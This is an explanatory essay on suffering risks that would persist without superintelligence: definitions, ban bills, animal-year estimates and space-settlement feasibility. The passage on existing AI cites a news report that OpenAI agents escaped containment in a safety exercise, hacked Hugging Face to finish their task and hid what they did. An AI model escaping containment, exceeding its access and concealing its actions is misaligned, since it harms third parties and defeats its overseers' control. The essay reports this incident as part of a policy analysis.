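# Astronomical suffering risks that remain without superintelligence

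## What is an astronomical suffering risk, and what is a future without superintelligence?

An astronomical suffering risk (suffering risk or s-risk) is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. If humans or their successors eventually settle space, the number of sentient beings, those with experiences that feel good or bad, could grow enormously. If even a small share of them lived wretched lives, their suffering could exceed that of every war, famine and plague so far. Much of the writing on s-risks centres on superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of suffering minds because they were useful to it, so some people favour never building one. A lasting decision not to build superintelligence, whether voluntary or enforced, is called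 relinquishment.

Whether a world without superintelligence could still have the worst futures for suffering depends on how much suffering counts as astronomical and on what people in that world could still do. For example, people could do far more in a world that banned superintelligence but kept its rockets than in one that had lost its power grid.

### How much suffering counts

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as the risk of an outcome that brings severe suffering in astronomical amounts, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Read literally, that total includes the suffering of wild animals as well as people, over the whole history of life. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sets a somewhat lower threshold, several orders of magnitude above current suffering. Even by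 that threshold, Baumann does not count today's animal farming as an s-risk that has already come true, though farmers slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals in 2012 (a UN figure cited by Sotala and Gloor).

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor use a different standard in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last edited in 2019). They define s-risks as events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* explains that the expected amount is an average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. The average includes only suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over.

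An outcome can pass the 2017 test and fail the relative one. Suppose settlers carry wildlife to a thousand planets, and each planet goes on to hold as much suffering as Earth has held so far. The result is a thousand times all the suffering in Earth's history, which is astronomical by the 2017 definition. Now suppose that some other possible futures are so vast that the expected total comes to a trillion times Earth's history. The thousand planets then amount to a billionth of it, which is hardly significant on a cosmic scale. (The numbers are invented, and how large a future must really be is a calculation of its own.)

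The relative measure makes it hard to compare futures with and without superintelligence. Giving up superintelligence could reduce the total suffering we expect by removing some of the largest futures. Suffering on the same thousand planets might then count as cosmically significant, even though no more animals suffered there. The comparison needs a fixed threshold, which is a good reason to keep "s-risk" in the 2017 sense.

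Under either definition, an event can be an s-risk even if the future is good on balance. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. The event still counts as an s-risk, although only one being in ten billion is unhappy. Sotala and Gloor use other names for worse cases. In a "net suffering outcome", lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational" net suffering outcome, they do so across everyone who will ever live. Classical utilitarians might accept an astronomical amount of suffering if it were unavoidable in bringing about even more happiness, while people who give priority to suffering would mostly refuse. Showing that most people would live well if superintelligence were relinquished therefore does not show that the s-risks would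 be gone.

### How such suffering could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. *Incidental* s-risks arise as a side effect of other aims. Factory farming has this structure on a small scale, since customers want cheap meat and the cheapest way to produce it makes animals suffer. An astronomical version would be people terraforming other planets (changing them so that Earth life can live there) and spreading wild animals to them, along with hunger, parasites and predators. Baumann counts this case as incidental because humans would spread the animals.

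*Agential* s-risks come from someone's intention to cause harm. His examples include a sadistic ruler whose technology multiplies the damage sadism can do. The category also includes agents who take no pleasure in cruelty but threaten terrible outcomes in a war to make the other side yield.

*Natural* s-risks can arise without a powerful agent. One example would be animals like those on Earth suffering on many planets that no civilisation had ever touched. Baumann finds this type the least worrying because astronomers have seen no sign of alien life and he knows of little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale. DiGiovanni takes it more seriously, pointing out that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens does not imply an absence of sentient animals on habitable planets, of which the Milky Way may have billions.

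This typology does not refer to superintelligence. A superintelligence could be the agent behind an incidental or an agential s-risk, but so could a human government or a company. Sotala and Gloor make a distinction more directly relevant to relinquishment, between suffering that a superintelligence might cause and suffering that it might prevent. The first group includes the pain of worker programs and the suffering of sentient beings in simulations that the superintelligence runs for research. The second includes suffering from economic competition that rewards unhappy workers, and from technologies that let cruel people be cruel on a larger scale.

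Sotala and Gloor's second list covers outcomes that could happen without a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. They think a superintelligence is the most likely way to get a singleton. Their examples include uploaded human brains that work without rest and video games full of sentient characters. Somebody would have to invent these things first, and it is an open question whether people could do that without a superintelligence's help. The list may therefore include outcomes that aren't part of the *residual risk*, the expected astronomical suffering that remains after relinquishment.

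### Why improbable futures carry so much weight

Hardly anyone argues that a particular s-risk is likely, and DiGiovanni himself thinks the worst ones are much less likely than human extinction. The argument for worrying about them is based on expected suffering, which is the amount of suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability.

If there is a 99% chance of a future with one unit of suffering and a 1% chance of a future with 10,000 units, the likely future contributes 0.99 units to the expected suffering and the unlikely one contributes 100. The unlikely future therefore accounts for about 99% of the expected suffering. The improbable futures that contain by far the most suffering make up the *suffering tail*.

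Whether the real future has this shape is disputed. DiGiovanni offers two reasons to think so. Familiar sources of misery such as poverty and congenital disease may shrink without special effort as people grow richer and more capable. And present suffering, however great, is small next to what a civilisation spread over many star systems could produce, so things could get worse by much more than they could get better. He also gives the objections that nobody has direct evidence of an s-risk and that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards something other than suffering. The second objection is weaker against incidental s-risks, where no one has to want the suffering. The first is harder to answer, because multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number can give almost any result if the probability is a guess.

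The Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that although each scenario may be improbable, there are many, and only one has to happen. With twenty independent routes at 1% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 18%. This calculation assumes that the routes are independent and that 1% is a fair estimate for each, and there is no record from which to check either assumption. Baumann calls his own scenarios "informed guesses" and suspects that together they may cover only a small fraction of all s-risks.

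If the tail does hold most of the expected suffering, relinquishment should be judged by its effect on the tail. It could be very valuable even if it barely changed the typical future, as long as most of the ways the worst futures could come about involve superintelligence. But if futures just as bad could come about in other ways, relinquishment could prevent a spectacular class of disasters and still leave most of the risk in place.

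### Three futures without superintelligence

"No superintelligence" can describe at least three worlds, which differ in the technology people would still have. In one, a ban on superintelligence lasts while other technology advances. In another, governments or companies hold superintelligence back for a time, and then somebody builds it. In a third, technology as a whole stops advancing or collapses because of a deliberate halt, a war or some other catastrophe, so nobody builds superintelligence.

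| | Lasting ban | Delay that ends | General halt or collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Keep improving | Keep improving | Stay at today's level or disappear |
| Biotechnology | Keeps improving | Keeps improving | Stays at today's level or disappears |
| Computing | Keeps improving, perhaps with controls on AI chips | Keeps improving, perhaps with controls until the delay ends | Stays at today's level or disappears |
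| Existing AI | Remains in use and may improve, short of superintelligence | Remains in use, then gives way to stronger systems | Stops improving, or disappears with its hardware |
| Superintelligence | Never | Later | Not unless people recover and try again |

Only the lasting ban is full relinquishment. A delay postpones the dangers of superintelligence and may reduce them if people use the time well, but it does not remove them. A collapse prevents far more than superintelligence, because people without rockets or computers can neither terraform a planet nor build a digital mind. A ban on superintelligence would not have that effect. But a collapse is not necessarily safe, because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, a civilisation that rebuilt itself might do so with worse values and fiercer arms races than the present one.

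A ban on superintelligence would also have to hold for an extraordinarily long time, because settling space would take centuries at least. DiGiovanni observes that the distances between star systems could severely weaken settlers' ability to coordinate. If a ban held on Earth for five hundred years and then failed in one remote colony, it would only have delayed superintelligence.

The "existing AI" row covers more than *narrow AI*, which means systems that perform well in limited domains, such as a chess engine or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A ban on superintelligence adopted in 2026 would begin in a world that already has general-purpose models, which fall somewhere between narrow AI and superintelligence and already do things that alarm governments. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped containment during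 a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to help complete their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Getting back to narrow AI would mean withdrawing systems that people use every day, which is a much larger demand than a ban on building superintelligence.

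### What current proposals would prohibit

Most current proposals would delay superintelligence. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The full text, given in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". As written, this is a delay with two conditions, though anyone who thinks the conditions can't be met can sign it as a permanent ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent signatory, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The institute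 also wants developers to keep building controllable AI tools for specific problems in fields such as health and energy.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, asks for an option to slow down AI development, which falls short of a decision to slow down and even further short of relinquishment. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, which calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Fortune quotes them. Society may need "the option to buy time", according to a passage that Reece (2026) reproduces on his weblog.

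US lawmakers have also proposed delays. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws ask the AI companies to agree on a common pace until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress in capability. A bill before the US Senate (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress has passed safeguards against the dangers of AI. Because the bill restricts computing directly, it might also slow other uses of large computers. Researchers have drafted an international agreement to delay superintelligence, again only until developers can build it safely.

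Two bills come closer to a lasting ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one on 3 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government would pursue international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The ban would be permanent and would also cover AI that builds AI, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Existing products would remain available, and Casar told reporters that no one would take away ChatGPT.

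The British bill is the work of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's director, Miotti, argues that slowing down does not address the underlying danger, and that a ban should let other AI development continue. The text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is more intrusive than that suggests. It would make automating AI research a crime, require the government to monitor the supply of AI chips, and oblige developers to avoid material improvements in four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would also have to watch for gains in other abilities that might spill over into these four.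 Programming skill carries over to hacking quite easily, so the rule could slow progress on all general-purpose models.

The last of the four skills, the ability to design or produce dangerous technologies independently, matters for space. The bill lists vehicles and robotic systems "capable of causing physical harm" alongside biological and nuclear weapons. Read literally, that might cover an AI system that could design an uncrewed spacecraft by itself, though human engineers could still design one.

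Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Scripps News considers the American bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law in Britain, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill.

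The bills are still useful guides to what a ban would leave in place, but their definitions of superintelligence differ on a point that matters for s-risks. Consider a *whole brain emulation*, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as it does. The summary of 3 September defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. An emulation of an ordinary office worker matches human performance by design, so if it counts as AI at all, the ban would seem to cover it. The Scripps News report on the bill's unveiling on 23 September describes a system that *exceeds* human performance across most tasks, which would not cover the emulation. The British definition depends on whether a system can overpower or evade the army, the police, the intelligence services or the government, so it would not cover a single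 emulated office worker either.

None of these definitions depends on whether the system can suffer. A developer could comply with the 23 September wording or the British definition while running an enormous number of digital minds (possibly sentient minds that run on computers), as long as each was no more capable than a person and together they posed no threat to the state. The prohibitions also cover only AI and the means of building it, so they don't apply to crewed rockets, livestock or human dictators.

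## How large must a future be, and could people reach that size without superintelligence?

If superintelligence were banned but space travel and animal farming were not, an s-risk would remain only if people could use them to cause enough suffering. The 2017 definition of an s-risk requires vastly more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history. Nobody can measure that total, but a rough substitute is the number of animal-years, where one animal-year is one animal alive for one year. The total so far is the average number of sentient animals alive at a time, multiplied by the number of years they have existed. A future of farms, wild animals or digital minds would have to exceed that number.

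### The threshold in animal-years

Most vertebrates alive today are fish. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a compilation of ecological studies whose author calls the results amateur estimates, puts fish at 10^13 to 10^15 or more and wild land vertebrates at 10^11 to 10^14. *What's alive right now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 10^15 fish. A working figure of 10^14 vertebrates is midway through the 10^13 to 10^15 range on a logarithmic scale. Fish fossils go back roughly 500 million years, and early seas presumably held fewer fish, so 400 million years at today's numbers seems a fair allowance. That gives 4 × 10^22 vertebrate-years.

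Farming is tiny in scale compared with this. The world's farmers kept about 24 billion land animals in 2007, according to Reducing Suffering. If a settled planet kept 10^11 farmed vertebrates, about four times as many to allow for farmed fish, it would take 400 billion years to match Earth's history. The Sun has only about five billion years left in its present phase. A thousand such planets would take 400 million years, and a million would take 400,000 years.

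The future total must vastly exceed the past one, not just match it, and the definition gives no number for "vastly". If it means a thousand times as much, all of these times become a thousand times longer, and even the million planets would take 400 million years.

The answer depends on which animals count. Someone who doubts that fish can suffer might count only the 10^12 land vertebrates, which lowers the historical total to 4 × 10^20 animal-years. A thousand planets of farmed birds and mammals would then match it in 4 million years instead of 400 million. Including insects raises the total. Reducing Suffering estimates that there are 10^17 to 10^19 land arthropods (insects, spiders, mites and their relatives). With 10^18 of them, the total over the same period is 4 × 10^26 animal-years, ten thousand times the total for vertebrates including fish, and the thousand farm planets would need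 four trillion years to match it.

Counting animals equally overstates the importance of insects if an insect feels less than a fish. *How many neurons are there?* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2017) estimates that Earth holds 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, most of them split roughly evenly among small land arthropods, fish and nematodes (tiny worms). If suffering scales with neurons, which is a guess, adding the arthropods to the fish only about doubles the historical total.

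If settlers stocked a thousand planets with copies of Earth's wildlife, those planets would match the suffering in Earth's history in 400,000 years. This holds whichever species we count, because the number of animals appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

A year in a battery cage may also contain more suffering than a year in the sea. If it contains a hundred times as much, a thousand farm planets would take 4 million years to match the suffering in history. Nobody knows the right weight, and wild animals could even deserve the greater one, since a count of living animals misses most of the young that die soon after hatching.

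The threshold drops furthest if only suffering that people caused counts. According to figures DiGiovanni cites, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. That is about two trillion deaths in fifty years, or roughly 10^12 animal-years, since farm animals live short lives. Raising this to 10^13 allows for earlier livestock and for the suffering people have caused one another. One planet with 10^11 farmed vertebrates would match that in a century and exceed it a thousandfold in 100,000 years, so Earth alone could produce an s-risk in this sense. Including invertebrates would raise the human-caused total by less than it raises the total for all suffering, because natural processes probably cause the vast majority of the harm to them, as Rethink Priorities' *The scale of direct human impact on invertebrates* notes. But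 the 2017 definition isn't limited to suffering that people caused, so its threshold remains 4 × 10^22.

### Which futures could qualify

The number of beings a future could hold depends mostly on its energy supply. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, starts from 11 billion people on Earth and multiplies by two billion, the ratio of the Sun's total output to the power that sustains life on Earth. The result is about 2 × 10^19 people for one star. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) gives a much smaller figure of 10^16 people at very high standards of living for a *Dyson sphere* (a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun).

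Newberry assumes that each digital mind uses about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that digital minds get 1% of the available sunlight. That would support roughly 10^14 of them on Earth and 10^23 around the Sun.

*Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage posted on LessWrong, assumes that one in ten stars in the Milky Way has a planet that people could live on, after terraforming if necessary. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so it would have at least 10 billion such planets.

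| Future | Beings alive at once | Time to match Earth's history | Time to exceed it a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms on Earth | 10^11 | 400 billion years | 400 trillion years |
| Farms on 1,000 planets | 10^14 | 400 million years | 400 billion years |
| Three farm animals each for 10^16 people around the Sun | 3 × 10^16 | 1.3 million years | 1.3 billion years |
| Farms that use the Sun's whole output | 2 × 10^19 | 2,000 years | 2 million years |
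| Farms on 10 billion planets | 10^21 | 40 years | 40,000 years |
| Digital minds on 1% of Earth's sunlight | 10^14 | 400 million years | 400 billion years |
| Digital minds on 1% of the Sun's output | 10^23 | 5 months | 400 years |

The times assume that every being suffers as much as an average wild vertebrate, and that a farm animal needs about as much power as a person. If there are really 10^15 fish, all the times increase tenfold. The thousandfold excess in the third row would then be impossible to reach, because it would take 13 billion years and the Sun will not last that long.

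Earth alone is not large enough. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) uses an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years. If the number of wild vertebrates stayed at today's level, they would add 10^23 animal-years in that time, or two and a half times the past total. That is grim, but hardly "vastly" more.

Digital minds on Earth come closer to the required size. There would be too few of them if each counted the same as a fish. But 10^14 minds, each with as many neurons as a human brain (about 86 billion), would together have 9 to 90 times as many neurons as all the animals alive today. Weighted by neurons, they would match the total for all animals in Earth's history in 5 to 50 million years, though exceeding it a thousandfold would still take billions of years.

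A few towns on Mars would fall far short of the threshold, and even a thousand farmed planets would be too few unless farmed lives count as much worse than wild ones. Three kinds of future pass it comfortably: a civilisation that uses a large share of the Sun's output, one that has spread over much of the galaxy, and a very large amount of computing in space. Newberry puts the galaxy's capacity at 10^25 lives per century, but his own method, multiplying the Sun's capacity by the number of stars, gives about 10^30. The error doesn't matter here, because either population would pass the historical total within days.

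### From a space station to a settlement that feeds itself

The first obstacle is the energy needed to leave Earth. Each kilogram needs about 63 megajoules to escape Earth and about 3 to escape the Moon, not counting the fuel a rocket burns to lift its own fuel. Settlers would therefore have to build any settlement large enough to matter mostly from material found on the Moon, asteroids or other planets.

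*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* describes how that might begin. The factory would have a power station, a plant that turns ore into steel, aluminium, plastic and propellant, and workshops that make these into more machines. Operators on Earth would run a lunar factory by remote control, while astronauts would supervise the factories on Mercury, on Mars and in the asteroid belt. The estimated cost of settling the solar system is $500 billion or more. That seems very low for such a project, though people would have less to launch if the factory made most of its own parts.

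People also need air, water and food. Crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, but they rely on regular deliveries from Earth. A settlement that relies on deliveries can grow only as large as those deliveries can support. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years, and the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. Gottlieb, drawing on a 2019 study by Cannon and Britt, says it would take at least a hundred years to build a Martian colony that could feed a million people.

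Nobody has been born off Earth, and it is unknown whether people, hens or pigs could produce healthy young for generations in the gravity of the Moon (a sixth of Earth's) or Mars (a little over a third). If they couldn't, settlements there would need constant immigration. A large rotating habitat would avoid the problem, because its spin presses people against the floor much as gravity does. Newberry favours building away from planets anyway, because construction takes less energy outside a gravity well and there is no weather.

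As of 2026, the only people living off Earth are the crews of stations in low orbit, who return after some months. Nobody has been to Mars, and nobody has built a self-replicating factory in orbit or on the Moon. Newberry noted in 2021 that government agencies and private companies, including SpaceX, were seriously considering settling Mars over the following decades. Even if one of them succeeds, a colony of a million people would be about a ten-billionth of the smaller Dyson-sphere population in the table. The argument that people could reach the threshold depends on what physics allows over centuries or millennia, and today's space programmes add little evidence either way.

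Other stars are even harder to reach. The nearest are a little over four light-years away, and a spacecraft travelling at the speed of the Voyager probes, launched in the 1970s, would take about 75,000 years to get there. Nuclear propulsion could in principle reach a few per cent of the speed of light. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) uses a speed of 1%, at which the trip would take more than four centuries, and mentions designs such as Project Daedalus that would take about one century.

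At 1% of light speed, a crewed ship of 10,000 tonnes would have about 4.5 × 10^19 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what the world now uses in a month. It would also have to brake, and its engines would waste much of their fuel's energy, but a civilisation much richer than ours could supply enough. It would be harder for the people aboard to keep a sealed habitat working for four hundred years without resupply and raise about fifteen generations inside it. Machines would need neither the habitat nor the new generations, which is why calculations of how far a civilisation could spread usually assume self-replicating probes.

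### Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send such probes to every galaxy still within reach. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe with so many stars shows no sign of aliens. They offer the calculation to show what is possible and don't claim that anyone is likely to do it this way.

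Armstrong and Sandberg make two assumptions about technology. Over the long term, people can reproduce any natural process under their own control, and they can automate any task they can perform. Since living things copy themselves and brains think, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence follow from the first assumption. They consider it plausible that both will be available within the next few millennia.

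The first step is the payload, a "replicator" that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds whatever comes next, including more replicators. The engineer Robert Freitas designed one in 1980 that weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg use that as an upper limit and choose 30 grams for their main case. They cite the acorn as a precedent, since it can weigh a gram and builds a large, solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Thirty grams is the paper's boldest assumption, because no engineer knows how to build a replicator that small and the probe's whole mass depends on it.

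The replicator then needs a rocket to stop at its destination. The relativistic rocket equation gives the fuel:

Δv = c × tanh((I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁))

Here Δv is the speed the probe must lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking, and I is the engine's specific impulse, which measures how much push each kilogram of fuel provides. The starting mass rises exponentially with the speed. A fission rocket with I/c of 0.0397 needs about 31 tonnes at the start to bring 30 grams to rest from half the speed of light. From 80% of light speed, it would need more than 30 million tonnes. The speed chosen for each type of rocket is therefore the fastest that keeps the probe's mass manageable.

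At such speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume each probe could survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast, estimate how many larger impacts it would suffer, and add spares. Two probes per galaxy are enough at the lower speeds, but they allow forty at 99% of light speed.

To power the launches, machines would take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into thin mirrors orbiting the Sun. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the available energy would be used to throw material into space, and each batch would take five years to become working collectors, which would then power more mining. Because each batch would speed up the next, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

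Finally, fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns fire the probes, so that they carry fuel only for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors capture a third of the Sun's output and that half of this energy reaches the probes as motion. Dividing the energy of all the launches by that power gives the time the project would take:

| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
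|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title refer to the fusion case. In each galaxy, the replicators would build new swarms of collectors and launch more replicators to the stars there, so nearly every star would be two or three generations of machines away from the Sun.

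Armstrong and Sandberg name the density of dust and the efficiency of the rockets as their weakest assumptions. They assume that a fission rocket achieves 90% of its theoretical efficiency, while the reactor designs they cite for comparison could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, the fission probe would have a starting mass of about 3,400 tonnes instead of 31, by the same equation. If there were ten times as much large dust, even leaving our local group of galaxies would be difficult.

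Neither weakness affects the dismantling of Mercury, which matters more for s-risks than the rockets do. A civilisation that collected a third of the Sun's output could support enough farms or computers to far exceed the threshold without leaving the solar system.

### How much intelligence would the machines need?

The 31-year estimate for building a swarm assumes that machines can mine, refine, manufacture and repair without human help. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* says a fully robotic factory like this is beyond current technology and will be possible only in the very distant future, if at all. The paper's own plan relies on people for the intelligence that the machines lack.

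Human guidance would make growth slower, but perhaps not slow enough to matter. One square kilometre of collectors would have to double about 55 times to become a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. That would take about 1,400 years if the area doubled every 25 years, and about 5,500 if it doubled every century. Both periods are long by the standards of governments, but short compared with the upper end of the 2,000 to 2 million years that the farms would then need. These estimates assume that growth never stalls, which is a strong assumption over 55 doublings.

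Probes at other stars can get less guidance from home, since even at the nearest one a probe would wait more than eight years for an answer to a question, so they have to carry their own intelligence. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* describes a set of different robots that can together copy the whole set from local materials. The design also requires an AI system that did not exist when the paper appeared. Armstrong and Sandberg say that Freitas's 500-tonne probe needed only basic AI, and they also mention programmed cells and modified animal brains as possible routes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) imagines probes "of vast intelligence", but their builders are aliens at least a thousand years more advanced than we are.

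Running a mine and a factory unaided for centuries is demanding and may require a lot of general competence, because no designer can foresee every breakdown on an unknown asteroid. But mining and manufacturing are only a small part of what a superintelligence could do, and a much less capable AI could probably do both.

It is less clear whether a ban would permit that AI. Under ControlAI's bill, AI that could overpower a state counts as superintelligence, and an industrial system that could double itself without people might be able to do that. The bill also limits AI that develops high-risk technology by itself, which might stop the project earlier. A strict ban could therefore leave only crewed ships. These can also replicate, since Armstrong and Sandberg count a ship with human couples, life support and an onboard factory as a self-copying probe, though a heavy and socially difficult one.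 They cite an estimate that slow starships would take 50 million to one billion years to settle the disc of the galaxy. Self-replicating probes could fill it in 4 million to 300 million years, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*.

Superintelligence would presumably shorten all this. DiGiovanni lists space settlement among the things AI may enable, because people can copy software far faster than they can train engineers. Relinquishment would then delay large settlements, perhaps by thousands of years, and give people time to decide what to allow in space. It would prevent them only if some step needs a mind much better than ours, and none of the steps above obviously does.

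### Reasons to doubt that large settlements will happen

Many thoughtful people think space colonisation is a fantasy. Ćirković (2022) collects their views in *The nutshell kings* in order to attack them. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls it a "nonstarter". Lynda Williams wrote in 2010 that human missions to Mars guarantee "only the death of any member who attempts the journey". Launius (2017) found that the American public has never much wanted to pay for spaceflight, and that this probably won't change.

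Ćirković replies that a Pinker among our earliest ancestors would have advised them to stay in one East African gorge, with charts to show how deadly Tibet or Alaska would be. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those migrants found air, water and food wherever they went, and their children grew up in the gravity their bodies had evolved for. Gottlieb makes the more careful claim that there is probably no barrier in principle to settling space, which leaves open whether anyone will pay for it.

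*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) points out that people don't fund everything that is feasible and interesting. It assumes that intelligent beings live for a few thousand years at most, which would give them little reason to care about stars whose news would arrive after their deaths. They would want probes that explore neighbouring systems, but not probes that can reproduce for ever. The paper also argues that copying errors would build up over generations of probes until the copies no longer work.

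A civilisation with this horizon might settle the more than ten thousand stars within a hundred light-years. Farms on ten thousand planets would take 40 million years to match the suffering in Earth's history and 40 billion to exceed it a thousandfold, so they would not amount to an s-risk, but swarms of energy collectors around the same stars would. Copying errors threaten Armstrong and Sandberg's plan less than a slow spread from star to star, because they have only two or three generations in which to accumulate.

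The argument from lack of demand works only if nobody wants to expand into space. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a few enthusiasts would be enough, such as a religious group, a space society, or utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy people. Others might leave to escape a dominant power, which might then send probes everywhere to stop them. As a civilisation gets richer, smaller groups can afford to go. This seems right for probes that weigh a few tonnes, but less convincing for the first self-sufficient settlement, which no small group could afford.

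The absence of visible alien civilisations may be evidence that expansion is hard. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) examines what follows from the self-indication assumption, a contested rule under which observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers in their situation exist. If civilisations expanded often and quickly, they would by now have filled most of the space in which newcomers like us could appear. Under this assumption, we should therefore favour hypotheses on which expansion is rare or slow.

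The model divides the probability of each possible expansion speed by the cube of that speed, then rescales the results to add up to one. Someone who initially thought 10% and 90% of light speed equally likely would end up more than 99% confident in the slower one. The model makes a similar but milder correction to the chance that a civilisation like ours ever expands, dividing the probability of each possible value by the value itself. A search of the sky that found no other civilisations would undo part of the correction to speed. These results concern expansion between galaxies and have little bearing on a swarm around a single star, because such a swarm would not affect anyone in another galaxy.

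### Settlement as a multiplier of other risks

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* treats the ability to settle space as a risk factor, something that makes other dangers more likely or more severe. If humanity never expands into space, the suffering it can cause stays limited, however badly it behaves. The essay's other risk factors are a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, weak security against people who want to do harm, and deep divisions over values. The author guesses that all four together would be more than four times as bad as any one, because a society's strengths in one area can partly make up for its failures in another. For instance, a fair political compromise might protect animals even if few people care much about them.

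Suppose, for illustration, that each settlement has a 1% chance of adopting some practice as cruel as the worst on Earth. A single settlement would probably never do so, but among ten thousand settlements, about a hundred would, each with its own victims. Spreading out also offers some protection, since no single bad decision would fix the fate of every settlement, but that doesn't lower the expected number of cruel ones.

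Distance could make cruel settlements hard to stop. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests that strong defences may be a bigger worry for s-risks than strong weapons, because nobody can deter a settlement that nobody can attack. Its neighbours would be safe from invasion but unable to help the people or animals inside. Weak defences would instead create a danger of war between settlements.

People can think that a hundred cruel settlements are worse than none without accepting negative utilitarianism, a minority view on which reducing suffering is all that matters. Ćirković nonetheless dismisses worries about suffering in space as the product of that view. Moral views do diverge over settlement as a whole, because it would also make human extinction less likely. Gottlieb argues that the value of this protection depends on whether the future it preserves is good on balance, which in turn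 depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering in the settlements and how much more weight suffering should get than happiness.

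## Would settlers spread the suffering of wild animals?

Settlers who wanted to live outdoors on another planet would have to give it a biosphere, and the only one they could copy is Earth's. Other people might send life to planets that no human would visit, because they value life for its own sake. Either way, the new ecosystems could hold far more animals than farms do. By the estimates above, Earth's wild vertebrates outnumber farmed ones by about a thousand to one.

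Several philosophers argue that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. If so, people who spread wildlife would mostly be spreading suffering.

### Large broods and short lives

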